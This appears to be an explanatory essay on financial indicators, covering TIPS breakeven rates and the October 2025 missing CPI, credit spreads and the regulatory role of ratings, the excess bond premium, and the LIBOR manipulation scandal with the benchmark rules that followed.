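The liquidity premium distorted breakeven rates most in the early years. During the financial turmoil of autumn 1998, investors rushed to buy the newest nominal Treasuries, which are the easiest to sell, and pushed their yields down. On 5 October the usual ten-year breakeven fell to 0.68 per cent, though hardly anyone can have expected inflation that low for a decade. Sack calculated an alternative breakeven using nominal Treasury securities that were about as hard to sell as TIPS and made matching payments. It was more than 0.3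 percentage points higher at around that time.

D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2010), in *Tips from TIPS*, estimated the liquidity premium for the whole period by modelling nominal yields, TIPS yields, inflation and survey forecasts together. When they assumed that TIPS had no liquidity premium, the model priced TIPS badly and implied odd inflation expectations. Adding a factor for the premium fixed both problems. They estimated the premium at between one and two percentage points in the early years, and about one point after that until shortly before they wrote. Ignoring the risk premium, a breakeven of 1.5 per cent could therefore have gone with expected inflation of 2.5 per cent. A central bank relying on that breakeven would have thought expected inflation was below 2 per cent when it was above.

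Their added factor picks up anything that makes TIPS yields differ from the true inflation-adjusted yield, so "liquidity" is partly an interpretation. Measures of trading conditions in TIPS account for around 80 per cent of the factor's variation, which strongly supports that interpretation. Gürkaynak and colleagues, with a simpler method, also found a large premium that faded by 2003. Spiegel (2026) notes in *Pricing Inflation Swaps in the Japanese Bond Market* that premiums of this kind still separate the price of a nominal US Treasury from that of a matching package of TIPS and derivatives. Japan has no such gap, which is a puzzle.

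### Why the raw number survived

Users kept the raw breakeven rate despite an error of a percentage point or more, mostly for practical reasons. Two people who subtract the same yields get the same answer, while a corrected rate depends on the model chosen, and a better model would change the historical values. The raw rate is also available every day, whereas the long-range survey that Gürkaynak and colleagues compared it with came out twice a year.

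Corrected estimates appear alongside the breakeven rate. The Cleveland Fed's monthly release *Inflation Expectations* uses a model based on financial data and surveys to estimate average inflation over the next one to 30 years. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve reported a decline in near-term inflation compensation and, separately, in model-based measures of expected inflation. Readers who distrust the model can still use the original series. Publishing both is probably right for any indicator with a known bias whose size people can estimate but not agree on.

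### One missing month, several answers

All of this depends on the CPI arriving each month, and the government shutdown left October 2025 without one. With the actual index values filled in, the Treasury's fallback is:

324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

ISDA's *Delayed Publication of the September 2023 level* (2023), guidance from the derivatives industry's trade body, sets out the rule that gave inflation swaps a different figure. The rule takes the index for the same month a year earlier and raises it by the latest 12-month change. October 2024's index was 315.664, so:

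315.664 × (324.800 / 315.301) = 325.174

The two rules use the same 12-month inflation rate but treat seasonal variation differently. The Treasury's rule spreads the year's inflation evenly over 12 months, which gives a rise of 0.25 per cent for October. The swap rule repeats the previous October's rise of 0.12 per cent. Since TIPS use the CPI before seasonal adjustment, the swap rule looks like the better estimate. In its 2023 guidance, ISDA used the swap rule to calculate a substitute of 307.686 for September 2023, in case a threatened shutdown delayed the real figure. The shutdown did not happen, and the BLS reported 307.789. The Treasury's rule would have given 307.948, which is further from the reported figure, though one month is weak evidence.

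Not all swaps used the second rule. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, had adopted it for the swaps they handle, according to *The CPI Quandary*, a note by ISDA's chief executive (O'Malia, 2025). Swaps outside clearing houses typically followed the Treasury's method first. A bank could therefore have held two swaps on the same inflation with different values for October.

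New swaps also needed an October index to set their starting value. ISDA's *Determining Initial Reference Index for New Trades referencing CPI-U* (2025) recommended the Treasury's figure for all of them, cleared or not. ISDA's members cared more about having one number than about which one. For new trades they were right, since a buyer and seller who both know the starting value can adjust the price to account for it, which people with existing contracts could not do.

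October's figure affected the final payment on the 20-year bond with the starting value of 198.47742, which matured on 15 January 2026, although NISA wrote that the figure would not matter for any maturing bond. The reference formula for that date gives October's index a weight of 17/31 and November's 14/31. Using 325.174 instead of 325.604 for October would have lowered the payment by about $119,000 per $100 million of original principal. An investor who had hedged the bond with a cleared swap on matching terms was exposed to that difference. This mismatch, a form of basis risk, came entirely from the fallbacks, since both contracts follow the same CPI whenever the BLS publishes one.

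The gap in the data also affected the breakeven rate. Reuters' *US government shutdown may prompt first-ever workaround for inflation-protected bonds* reported in late October that TIPS yields had risen slightly, which some traders attributed to uncertainty about the missing index. A higher TIPS yield lowers the breakeven, so the effect of missing inflation data could be mistaken for a fall in expected inflation.

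### Relying on the borrower's statistics

The US government owes money on TIPS, and one of its own agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), produces the consumer price index (CPI) that determines how much. In a $2.1 trillion market, a CPI that is 0.1 per cent too low saves the Treasury about $2.1 billion. Investors have accepted this because they trust the BLS to act independently. The Treasury states in its regulations that the BLS operates independently of the Treasury and that the Treasury has no control over the index.

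On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report that also cut the estimates for the two previous months by a combined 258,000. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because many employers answer the survey late. Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but withdrew the nomination within two months. A career official was running the bureau when the shutdown began on 1 October.

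The dispute was about jobs, but the BLS had reason to be careful with prices too. It needed October prices to calculate November's CPI, and its standard procedure when it has no current prices at all is to carry the last known ones forward. The bureau could have estimated a trend instead, but its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that a last-minute, unvetted judgement might have looked like manipulation, and that a change of method would have required public notice and comment.

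Carrying prices forward tends to understate inflation when prices are rising. Most prices were accurate again once staff collected them in November. Rents took longer, because the BLS surveys a different group of homes each month and returns to each group after six months. It recorded no rent increase for October, and that error stayed in the index until April 2026, when it surveyed the same group again. Rents and the estimated rental value of owned homes make up about a third of the CPI. If they were rising by 3 per cent a year, the missing month lowered the whole index by about 0.08 per cent. Bonds that matured in the meantime paid out on the lower figure, which will not be corrected.

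Deliberate understatement of inflation would be harder to spot in the breakeven rate. If investors expected the BLS to understate the CPI, they would pay less for TIPS, TIPS yields would rise and the breakeven rate would fall. Someone at the Federal Reserve might take that fall as good news about inflation. The breakeven rate reflects the inflation investors expect the BLS to report, so it represents expected inflation only while they expect those reports to be accurate.

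The TIPS contract covers a distorted index. If the CPI changes fundamentally, or a law or executive order alters it in a way that seriously harms investors, the Treasury Secretary can choose an alternative index. A similar clause for inflation-linked savings bonds makes the Secretary's decision final. Unlike the rule for a missing month, which is a formula anyone can check, the remedy for a distorted index depends on the judgement of an official who works for the borrower.

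## Credit spreads and the ratings behind them

A credit spread is the extra yield on a bond that might default, compared with a government bond of similar maturity. Like the breakeven rate, it is the difference between two yields, and it combines what investors expect with what they charge for bearing risk. Most published spreads also depend on credit ratings, the letter grades that private agencies give to borrowers and their bonds.

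### From a spread to a default rate

FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread*, a daily series in the St. Louis Fed's free public database, stood at 0.99 per cent on 7 September 2026. It covers US corporate bonds with a BBB rating, the lowest of the four "investment grade" categories (AAA is the highest). Suppose that bondholders recover 40 per cent of what a company owes them when it defaults, a common assumption in credit markets. They lose the other 60 per cent, and the spread just covers the expected loss if:

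default rate × (1 − recovery rate) = spread

With a recovery rate of 40 per cent, the implied default rate is 0.99 ÷ 0.60 = 1.65 per cent a year. With a recovery rate of 20 per cent it would be 1.24 per cent, and with 60 per cent it would be 2.48 per cent. Nobody knows the recovery rate before a default, so this is a rough estimate.

The 1.65 per cent figure is also several times too high as a forecast of defaults. Over recent decades, well under half a per cent of BBB companies have defaulted in an average year. The rest of the spread pays investors for other things, such as the difficulty of selling corporate bonds quickly and the chance that many companies will fail together in a recession.

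### Three kinds of published spread

The oldest data come from the rating agency Moody's, which publishes average yields on bonds in its top category, Aaa, and in Baa, its equivalent of BBB. The Aaa series begins in January 1919, according to the data site DatasetIQ. Moody's uses bonds with maturities of 20 years and above, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Moody's Corporate Bond Yields Restored in FRED* (2017). But a popular version of the spread, which FRED calculates daily, subtracts the yield on a ten-year Treasury from the Moody's yield. If 20-year Treasuries yield half a percentage point more than ten-year ones, that half point looks like credit risk. People accept this mismatch because no other series covers so much history. *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions* (2025), for example, includes both Moody's yields in a large statistical model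 of the economy.

The investment bank Merrill Lynch built a broader family of bond indices, which passed to Bank of America when it bought the firm during the financial crisis. By April 2018 the exchange operator ICE administered more than 5,000 of them, according to ICE Data Indices' *ICE US Treasury IOSCO Principles Report* (2018). Many corporate bonds don't trade on a given day, so some of the input data are estimates. An ICE affiliate estimates what a holder could get for each bond in an orderly sale, typically of $1 million or more. ICE's own staff may also apply "expert judgment" to prices, overseen by a governance committee, according to ICE Data Indices' *Benchmark Statement ICE Bond Index Family* (2023). By January 2026, funds worth $755 billion tracked indices from ICE Data Indices.

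Credit default swap indices avoid bond prices. The main North American index covers 125 investment-grade companies in equal shares, and every contract on it has the same terms. The buyer of protection pays a fixed 1 per cent a year, and an upfront payment covers the difference between that and the market price. If one company defaults, the seller pays the loss on 1/125 of the contract. On a $100 million contract with a 40 per cent recovery rate, that is $480,000. A committee of dealers and investors decides whether a company has defaulted, and an auction of the company's debt determines the recovery rate. A new list of companies starts every six months. Because the terms are identical, a trader can sell in the afternoon exactly what they bought in the morning, which keeps the market active and the price current.

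### Bonds that companies can repay early

Many companies can repay their bonds early. They tend to do so when interest rates have fallen and they can borrow more cheaply, which is when investors most want to keep the bonds. Investors therefore demand a higher yield on these bonds even if the company is certain to pay. A raw yield difference includes this extra yield, so it overstates credit risk.

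The option-adjusted spread (OAS) removes it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set out many possible paths for future interest rates, consistent with today's Treasury yields and the volatility of rates.
2. On each path, work out when the company would repay and what the investor would receive.
3. Discount those payments at the path's interest rates plus a constant spread, and average the results.
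4. Adjust the spread until the average equals the bond's market price.

An example with two interest-rate paths shows the effect. A company's two-year bond pays 6 per cent a year and costs 100, and the company can repay it at 100 after one year. The one-year Treasury rate is 4 per cent now and will be either 2 or 6 per cent next year, with equal weight on each. If it is 2 per cent, the company repays the 100. If it is 6 per cent, the company leaves the bond outstanding, and with a spread of 1.36 per cent the bond is then worth 106 ÷ 1.0736 = 98.73. The two values average 99.37. Adding the first year's interest of 6 and discounting at 5.36 per cent, the current Treasury rate plus the spread, gives the market price of 100, so the option-adjusted spread is 1.36 per cent.

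The raw difference in yield is much bigger than the OAS. In this example the company's bond yields 6 per cent and a two-year Treasury would yield 3.98, a difference of 2.02 percentage points. About a third of that is payment for the company's right to repay early. If investors recover 40 per cent in a default, the raw difference implies a default rate of 3.4 per cent a year and the OAS implies 2.3.

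Like a corrected breakeven rate, the OAS depends on the model used to estimate it. ICE calculates an OAS for each bond in an index and averages them, weighted by market value.

### Ratings inside the index

A bond's rating determines whether it goes into that average. ICE uses the average rating from the three large agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to ICE Data Indices' rules for the *ICE US Fallen Angel High Yield 10% Constrained Index*, which tracks bonds that have lost investment grade. S&P Global's *S&P 500 Bond Index Methodology* uses the lowest rating instead. If two agencies rate a bond BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, and the third rates it BB+, one step lower, the average is closer to BBB−. The bond is then investment grade under ICE's rule and junk under S&P's.

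Rating changes can also move an index's average spread when no price has changed. Suppose an investment-grade index holds ten bonds of equal size, nine with a spread of 1 per cent and one with a spread of 3, so the average is 1.2 per cent. If the agencies downgrade the tenth bond to junk, it leaves the index and the average falls to 1.0. If the junk index holds nine bonds of the same size with spreads of 4 per cent, adding the downgraded bond lowers its average from 4.0 to 3.9. Both indices then suggest that credit risk has fallen, although the only change was a downgrade. Real indices hold far more bonds, so the effect is usually small, but it grows when agencies downgrade many companies at once, as they do in recessions.

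### How ratings became law

US regulators gave ratings legal force in 1975. The SEC requires securities firms to hold enough liquid assets to pay their debts, and in calculating those assets a firm must value its bonds at a discount, or "haircut". The SEC wanted a smaller haircut for safer bonds, which it identified using ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a term that then covered S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Later, to qualify for the smaller haircut, bonds needed a rating in one of the top four categories from at least two such agencies, according to a 1997 SEC document. Bonds without these ratings could fall under general haircuts of 15 or 40 per cent (SEC, 2014).

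The SEC acknowledged in 2005 that it had adopted the term solely for these capital charges and had never defined it. By then Congress, other regulators and private contracts were using it too. An agency seeking recognition had no published standard to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) sums up the SEC's early approach as "we know it when we see it".

Once regulations relied on credit ratings, a high rating lowered costs for a bond's buyers whether or not they believed it. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, so the agencies were now selling a regulatory benefit as well as an opinion. Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, warned in 1995 that issuers would pay for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government". *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016), a brief from the US Treasury's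 Office of Financial Research, describes evidence that he was right. After the SEC recognised the agency DBRS in 2003, securities rose in value when their DBRS rating was higher than their other ratings and reduced regulatory requirements. DBRS's opinions presumably contained no more information than before, so the legal benefit is the most likely explanation. Anyone who certifies AI systems would face the same pressure if a certificate earned a cheaper insurance policy.

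### The mortgage ratings

The agencies' worst failure came in securities that banks built from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell the payments in layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses. The agencies often gave the top layers AAA ratings even if the loans were risky. The Congressional Research Service reports that private issuance grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006, and that by early 2007 rating such complex products brought in 53 per cent of Moody's revenue. An issuer who disliked one agency's rating could try another agency. Some issuers worked backwards from the agencies' models to find pools that would pass.

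The models also lacked data from periods of falling house prices. In July 2007, when defaults would clearly exceed the forecasts, the agencies began downgrading mortgage securities in huge numbers, some from high investment grade to junk within a short time. Investors whose rules required high ratings had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The insurer AIG had sold $379 billion of credit default swaps to financial institutions that wanted lower capital requirements, and those swaps worked only while AIG itself had a high rating.

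Bad incentives may not fully explain the failure. Many respected observers also expected house prices to keep rising, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. But Soroushian cites a study that found rating standards for mortgage securities fell from early 2005 to mid-2007, which a shared error about house prices would not by itself explain. Ratings on ordinary corporate bonds reportedly did not have the same problems. Credit spread indices use the corporate ratings, so the failure of mortgage ratings is a weaker argument against the indices than it first seems.

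### What replaced ratings, and what stayed

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*) and to choose other standards. The SEC removed ratings from its 1975 capital rule in January 2014. It did not replace them with credit risk models in Regulation M, a set of rules against manipulation during securities offerings, until June 2023. SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) remarked in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act* that this was almost thirteen years after the act.

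Soroushian sorts the replacements into three types. The most common is a definition in words. A bank may treat a bond as investment grade if it judges that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments, and it must justify that judgement to its supervisor. For complex securities, regulators provide a formula whose inputs include the share of loans at least 90 days behind on payments. For lending to governments, bank regulators use country risk classifications from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although the OECD warns that these do not measure the risk that a government will default.

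Each alternative to ratings has a weakness that ratings did not have. Banks have a reason to find their own bonds safe. The formula reacts only after borrowers have missed payments. A written definition doesn't divide bonds finely. The international capital rules known as Basel II put corporate bonds into four risk groups, but the later US rules have only one, so choosing a safer bond doesn't lower a bank's capital requirement. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, gives the difficulty of finding a universally accepted alternative as one of the main reasons the reform took this shape.

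Much stayed the same. State insurance regulators hired asset managers to model mortgage securities but kept using ratings for most other bonds. In 2020 the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to companies again required investment-grade ratings from major agencies. Issuers still pay for ratings, and Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* notes that the SEC never acted on a plan to assign agencies to issuers at random. The three large agencies account for about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings. Section 939A covers only federal rules, so it did not affect index providers. MSCI (2025) still uses the three agencies' ratings to decide which bonds are eligible for its indices.

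### Testing a spread against later recessions

Gilchrist and Zakrajšek (2012), in *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, built a spread from the market prices of individual bonds and tested whether it predicted economic activity. The bonds came from a large sample of US non-financial companies, going back to 1973. From each bond's yield, they subtracted the yield on a hypothetical Treasury security that makes the same payments on the same dates. The average of these differences, often called the GZ spread, avoids the mismatch in the Moody's series. It also covers bonds across the range of ratings, so a downgrade does not remove a bond from the average.

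They then estimated how much of each spread reflected the company's own risk of default. Their main measure was the *distance to default*:

DD = [ln(V/D) + μ − σ²/2] / σ

V is the company's value, D its debt, μ the expected growth in its value and σ the volatility of that value. A company worth $200 million with $100 million of debt, 5 per cent growth and 25 per cent volatility is at a distance of 2.85 standard deviations from being unable to cover its debt in a year's time. At 40 per cent volatility the distance is 1.66. A regression then predicts each bond's spread from this distance and features of the bond, such as its age, its rating and whether the company can repay early.

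The *excess bond premium* is the average actual spread minus the average predicted spread. If bonds yield 2.5 percentage points more than Treasuries and the model predicts 2.0, the premium is 0.5 points. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek interpret it as the price investors charge for bearing credit risk, beyond compensation for expected defaults. The spread had considerable power to predict economic activity, and most of that power came from the premium. When the premium rose by more than the current state of the economy explained, activity and asset prices later fell.

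The original tests were in-sample, meaning that they judged the model on the data used to fit it, which makes any model look better. NBER's *The Role of Financial Factors in Economic Fluctuations* describes a harder test by Gilchrist, Zakrajšek, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright. They forecast economic figures as they stood at the time, before later revisions, and included many other financial and economic indicators as possible predictors. Forecasts improved for every horizon from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, and the improvement came entirely from the credit spreads. This is good evidence that the spread is useful for forecasting, but weaker evidence that a higher premium causes downturns, because investors may see trouble coming before it shows up in the statistics. A central bank should consider this difference when deciding whether to calm the bond market, even though it doesn't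 matter for forecasting.

Federal Reserve staff later used the premium to estimate the chance of a recession within 12 months (Favara, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2016, *Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium*). The United States had only six recessions between 1973 and 2016, so even with hundreds of monthly observations, one unusual recession can change a model's estimates a good deal.

Since October 2016 the staff have posted the premium and the recession probability every month in a free file, on looser terms than any financial benchmark could have. According to *Updating the Recession Risk and the Excess Bond Premium* (2016), the series is a research product that staff can delay, revise or change without notice, and its whole history may change each month. For instance, company accounts arrive quarterly, so the staff hold them constant between reports and correct the premium later.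 Favara and colleagues describe the revisions as modest and mostly confined to recent months. Forecasters need the recent months, though, so a fair test of the premium would use each month's file as first posted. In July 2018 the file lacked six months of values until the staff replaced it six days later. Researchers still treat the premium as a standard input, as *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions* does.

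### Who owns the data

ICE's spreads have a formal administrator and a published methodology, but since April 2026 the ICE series on FRED have included only three years of observations. The notice of this limit was still there in September. The broad corporate series used to begin on 31 December 1996, according to DatasetIQ. Readers can no longer use FRED to judge whether a spread of 0.99 per cent is low by comparing it with the crisis of 2008 or the panic of March 2020, and against three calm years almost any rise would look alarming. FRED refers people who want more data to ICE.

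ICE licenses the daily values that remain on FRED for internal use only. Users need its written approval to publish them or to create a fund or other financial product that follows the index. If the agreement between ICE and FRED ends, public access can end too. Moody's terms, on FRED's *Moody's Seasoned Baa Corporate Bond Yield* page, also forbid copying or redistributing its data without written consent. ICE has a reasonable case for charging, because valuing thousands of bonds that rarely trade costs money. But readers can no longer use FRED to check research done in 2025 with the full history.

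The Federal Reserve's file on the excess bond premium is free and goes back to January 1973. It contains only the finished series, so recalculating them requires individual bond prices from commercial databases.

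## LIBOR and the rules for financial benchmarks

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an index of what large banks would pay to borrow from each other without collateral. Lenders used it to set the interest on company loans, mortgages and student debt, and traders settled swaps and futures on it. It was calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, which nobody routinely checked, whereas credit spreads come from bond prices and the VIX comes from quotes that dealers have to honour. At least $300 trillion of contracts depended on LIBOR, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the inquiry that the UK government ordered into the scandal. Many of today's rules for financial benchmarks are a response to what went wrong.

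### The question put to the banks

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade body, ran LIBOR from 1986. Every working day it asked each bank on a panel for the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. By 2012 LIBOR covered 15 loan lengths, from overnight to a year, in ten currencies, for a total of 150 rates a day. The BBA's agent, Thomson Reuters, ranked the answers for each rate, discarded roughly the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest. It published the average along with each bank's answer.

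Until 1998 the BBA had instead asked at what rate one "prime" bank would lend to another, according to ICE (2018), whose parent company took over LIBOR in 2014. After that, each bank answered for its own borrowing, so its answer was also a daily public statement about its financial health.

Three-month LIBOR had three parts: the overnight interest rates that people expected over the next three months, a premium for the chance that the borrowing bank would fail, and a premium for tying up the money. The premiums were small in calm years, but in October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, they added more than three percentage points to the dollar rate. Lenders wanted the premiums in the index because they could then pass an average bank's funding costs on to borrowers.

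### A discarded answer that still counts

Discarding the extreme answers only partly protects against lying. Suppose eight banks answer, and the administrator drops the two lowest and the two highest. Bank A's honest answer is 2.90 per cent, the lowest, and bank B's is 2.94 per cent.

| Answers | Two lowest, discarded | Middle four, averaged | Two highest, discarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
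| All honest | 2.90 (A), 2.94 (B) | 2.96, 2.98, 3.00, 3.02 | 3.06, 3.10 | 2.990 |
| A says 3.20 | 2.94 (B), 2.96 | 2.98, 3.00, 3.02, 3.06 | 3.10, 3.20 (A) | 3.015 |
| A and B say 3.20 | 2.96, 2.98 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.06, 3.10 | 3.20 (A), 3.20 (B) | 3.045 |

Bank A's figure is never included in the average, but its lie still raises the result by 0.025 percentage points. A's move from the bottom of the ranking to the top pushes the 2.96 out of the middle group and brings the 3.06 in. If A is due to receive three-month LIBOR on $10 billion of swaps, it gains $625,000 from the lie.

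Trimming limits the damage from absurd answers. Bank A could say 9 per cent and the result would still be 3.015, whereas a plain average of all eight answers would jump from 2.995 to 3.76. But trimming offers no protection if every bank shades its answer by the same amount, because the trimmed average then moves by that amount too.

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, used banks' real answers from 2005 to 2012 to measure how far the banks could have moved the rates. One bank could have moved the Australian dollar rate, which had a panel of seven, by an average of 1.13 basis points (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). It could have moved the US dollar rate, with 18 banks, by 0.45, and Euribor, the similar euro rate with 43 banks, by 0.17. Three banks acting together could have moved the US dollar rate by 1.50. Deutsche Bank calculated in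 September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. Using the median instead of the trimmed average would have cut the effect on the rates by about a third.

Outsiders had little chance of detecting manipulation from the submitted rates alone, because the highest and lowest dollar submissions were typically about 12 basis points apart and banks constantly changed rank. Investigators relied on emails and chat messages.

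### Two reasons to lie

Barclays was the first bank to settle, in June 2012. It paid $200 million to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, $160 million to the US Department of Justice and £59.5 million to Britain's Financial Services Authority. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012), from at least mid-2005 Barclays traders asked the staff who submitted its rates for figures that would help their trading positions, sometimes daily. One submitter replied "always happy to help". The order found that Barclays had no specific controls on how staff chose the figures and didn't require them to document their decisions.

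At UBS, derivatives traders submitted the bank's LIBOR estimates until September 2009. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which UBS accepted as true, describes a trader's request in March 2007 for a low three-month yen rate. The submitter said that an unbiased estimate would be about 0.69 per cent and submitted 0.67, but refused to deviate by seven basis points for fear of getting UBS banned. A year later the same trader, whose position gained or lost $2 million with each basis point, persuaded another submitter to submit a rate three basis points higher than planned. If that rate was among the eight that were averaged, the published rate rose by three-eighths of a basis point, worth $750,000 to the trader's position.

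UBS paid about $1.5 billion in total. The CFTC (2012) counted more than 2,000 instances of misconduct at the bank, some involving other panel banks and brokers, and found that UBS sometimes succeeded in moving yen LIBOR.

Banks also lowered their answers to protect their reputations. In August 2007 a Bloomberg reporter asked UBS why its overnight dollar figure had jumped, and a senior manager told staff to "err on the low side". At Barclays, managers told submitters not to stick the bank's "head above the parapet". The senior dollar submitter objected in writing that the resulting figures would not be honest prices, but then complied. The CFTC found no evidence that Barclays lowered these answers to move LIBOR. The bank wanted to look like its rivals, whose answers it thought were too low.

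On 16 April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that panel banks were understating their dollar borrowing costs, and the next day the BBA threatened to expel any bank that did so deliberately. Within two days UBS's three-month submission rose by 18 basis points and LIBOR itself rose by 17, which one bank could not have caused. Some of that may have been a real rise in borrowing costs, but the timing suggests that many banks had been understating theirs. UBS was soon keeping its submissions near the middle of the panel again. For about ten months from June 2008, its three-month dollar submission was identical to the published rate, even though it needed almost $60 billion from the Swiss authorities and the major rating agencies downgraded it twice.

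LIBOR therefore probably understated the strain on banks during the crisis, when central banks most needed to know about it. Officials suspected this, and the New York Fed's *MarketSource Report* (May 2008) discussed the evidence that banks were misquoting their rates.

By February 2013, US and UK regulators had fined three banks a total of more than $2.6 billion. Lloyds later paid the CFTC $105 million, according to Hedgeweek's *CFTC charges Lloyds over LIBOR manipulation*. The CFTC (2015) put Barclays' total at $715 million for three cases, which covered LIBOR, foreign exchange rates and ISDAFIX, a benchmark for swap rates. Anyone who supplies the data behind a benchmark and profits from its level has the same conflict of interest as these banks. That includes AI companies whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

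### Opinion where trades were missing

Banks could easily submit false rates because there were few trades to check them against. After Lehman failed, banks became wary of lending to each other for months at a time without collateral. Central banks supplied money instead, and new rules on capital and liquidity made unsecured borrowing between banks less attractive. LIBOR was still published every day because the BBA asked only what rate a bank *could* borrow at. In September 2008, one UBS employee told a colleague that LIBOR was "a made up number", and that for months the bank had not lent to its counterparties for longer than a day.

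HM Treasury's review noted that three- and six-month rates accounted for about 94 per cent of the swaps and floating-rate notes tied to LIBOR, yet there was very little lending in many currencies and maturities. As with the VIX's settlement auction, a small market determined payments in a far larger one.

The review still recommended keeping LIBOR. Its use had not noticeably fallen despite the scandal, and Martin Wheatley, who led the review, judged that replacing it quickly could destabilise markets and set off many lawsuits. He proposed regulating the banks' submissions, finding a new administrator, and dropping rates with too few trades behind them. He also wanted each bank's submission kept private for three months, so that a high figure would not make headlines the same day. The delay weakens the reputational motive to submit low figures, but it also stops outsiders from checking submissions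 promptly. This trade-off is probably unavoidable for an index based on a panel.

Under the new administrator, banks had to base their answers on actual transactions if possible, then on data derived from transactions, and otherwise on judgement, according to ICE's *USD LIBOR*. But this rule didn't increase the number of transactions. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that for one combination of currency and maturity the panel banks had made only 15 eligible loans in 2016.

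Using real transactions does not fully protect a benchmark from manipulation either. The CFTC found that in 2006 Lloyds TSB and HBOS sometimes raised their actual bids for sterling to push LIBOR up. This costs money, though, because a bank has to pay the higher rate it bids.

### The IOSCO Principles

IOSCO's 19 Principles of July 2013 apply to most financial benchmarks, including share indices, but not to official statistics such as the CPI. IOSCO expects the agencies that report oil prices to follow a separate set, which it adopted in 2012. The 2013 Principles fall into four groups.

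Under the five governance principles, one organisation, the administrator, is responsible for the whole index, even if it pays others to collect the data or do the calculation. It must document and disclose its conflicts of interest, and no one who produces the index may earn more because it goes up or down. It must also have a channel for whistleblowers and an oversight function, usually a committee, that reviews the index's design and challenges its results. If the administrator's owners have a stake in the index, the overseers must be independent and include a balanced range of users and others affected. The BBA's committee was made up largely of panel banks, and the public did not know who sat on it.

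Five more principles concern the quality of the benchmark. The index has to rest on an active market with real transactions between independent parties. IOSCO suggests a hierarchy of input data: a submitter's own transactions, other people's transactions, transactions in related markets, firm bids and offers, and finally expert judgement. An administrator may depart from this order if its published method allows it, and may use quotes for a volatility index because they come from a working options market. With each value, it should briefly explain what data it used and how much judgement it applied. It must also periodically review whether the underlying market is still big enough, a test that LIBOR's less popular rates would have failed years earlier.

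The principles on methodology require the administrator to publish its method, including the minimum data needed, what happens in a market crisis, how it corrects errors, and the index's known limitations. Before a material change, the administrator must explain its reasons, give users time to comment, and publish the comments with its replies. It must also have a written plan for ending the index, which might include running the old and new versions side by side, and should encourage users to put robust fallbacks in their contracts. If an index depends on submissions, the submitters must follow a code of conduct. IOSCO discourages submissions from trading staff but allows them with safeguards, because some small firms cannot separate the two jobs.

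The last four Principles deal with accountability. Staff who had no part in a disputed value must investigate complaints about it. An independent auditor checks whether the administrator follows its own rules. The auditor can be internal unless there are serious conflicts of interest. Administrators keep records for five years, including the reasons for any use of judgement and the names of those involved. Submitting banks must also record their traders' exposures to the index, which would have made UBS's requests much easier to find. Regulators can ask for all of this.

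IOSCO cannot fine anyone, and most of its members did not regulate benchmark administrators in 2013, so it relies mainly on publicity. It expects administrators to report every year how far they comply with its principles and to justify any departures, which means they largely assess themselves. This was still enough to change behaviour. IOSCO's follow-up review found a significant market reaction, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2015).

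### The EU Benchmarks Regulation

The European Union made similar requirements law in 2016, and most applied from 2018. At first the law covered nearly every index that an EU contract or fund used, however small. Fund managers, for example, could use only indices from approved administrators, although non-EU administrators were exempt until the end of 2025, according to Mondaq's *Upcoming changes to the Benchmarks Regulation relevant to fund management companies*.

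Since 1 January 2026, the EU's main benchmark rules have applied only to the largest financial benchmarks, classed as "critical", to "significant" ones, and to certain climate and commodity indices, according to CMS's *EU Benchmarks Regulation overhaul published*. An index behind €30 billion of contracts was covered in 2025 but is now usually exempt, unless an authority designates it as significant. An administrator based in the EU can still opt in, because the index exceeds the €20 billion minimum for doing so, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). Some administrators probably will, since supervision reassures clients.

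CIBOR, the Danish interbank rate, remained covered by the benchmark rules. FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* (2026) reported that the regulator had been told that contracts and instruments worth more than €50 billion use the rate.

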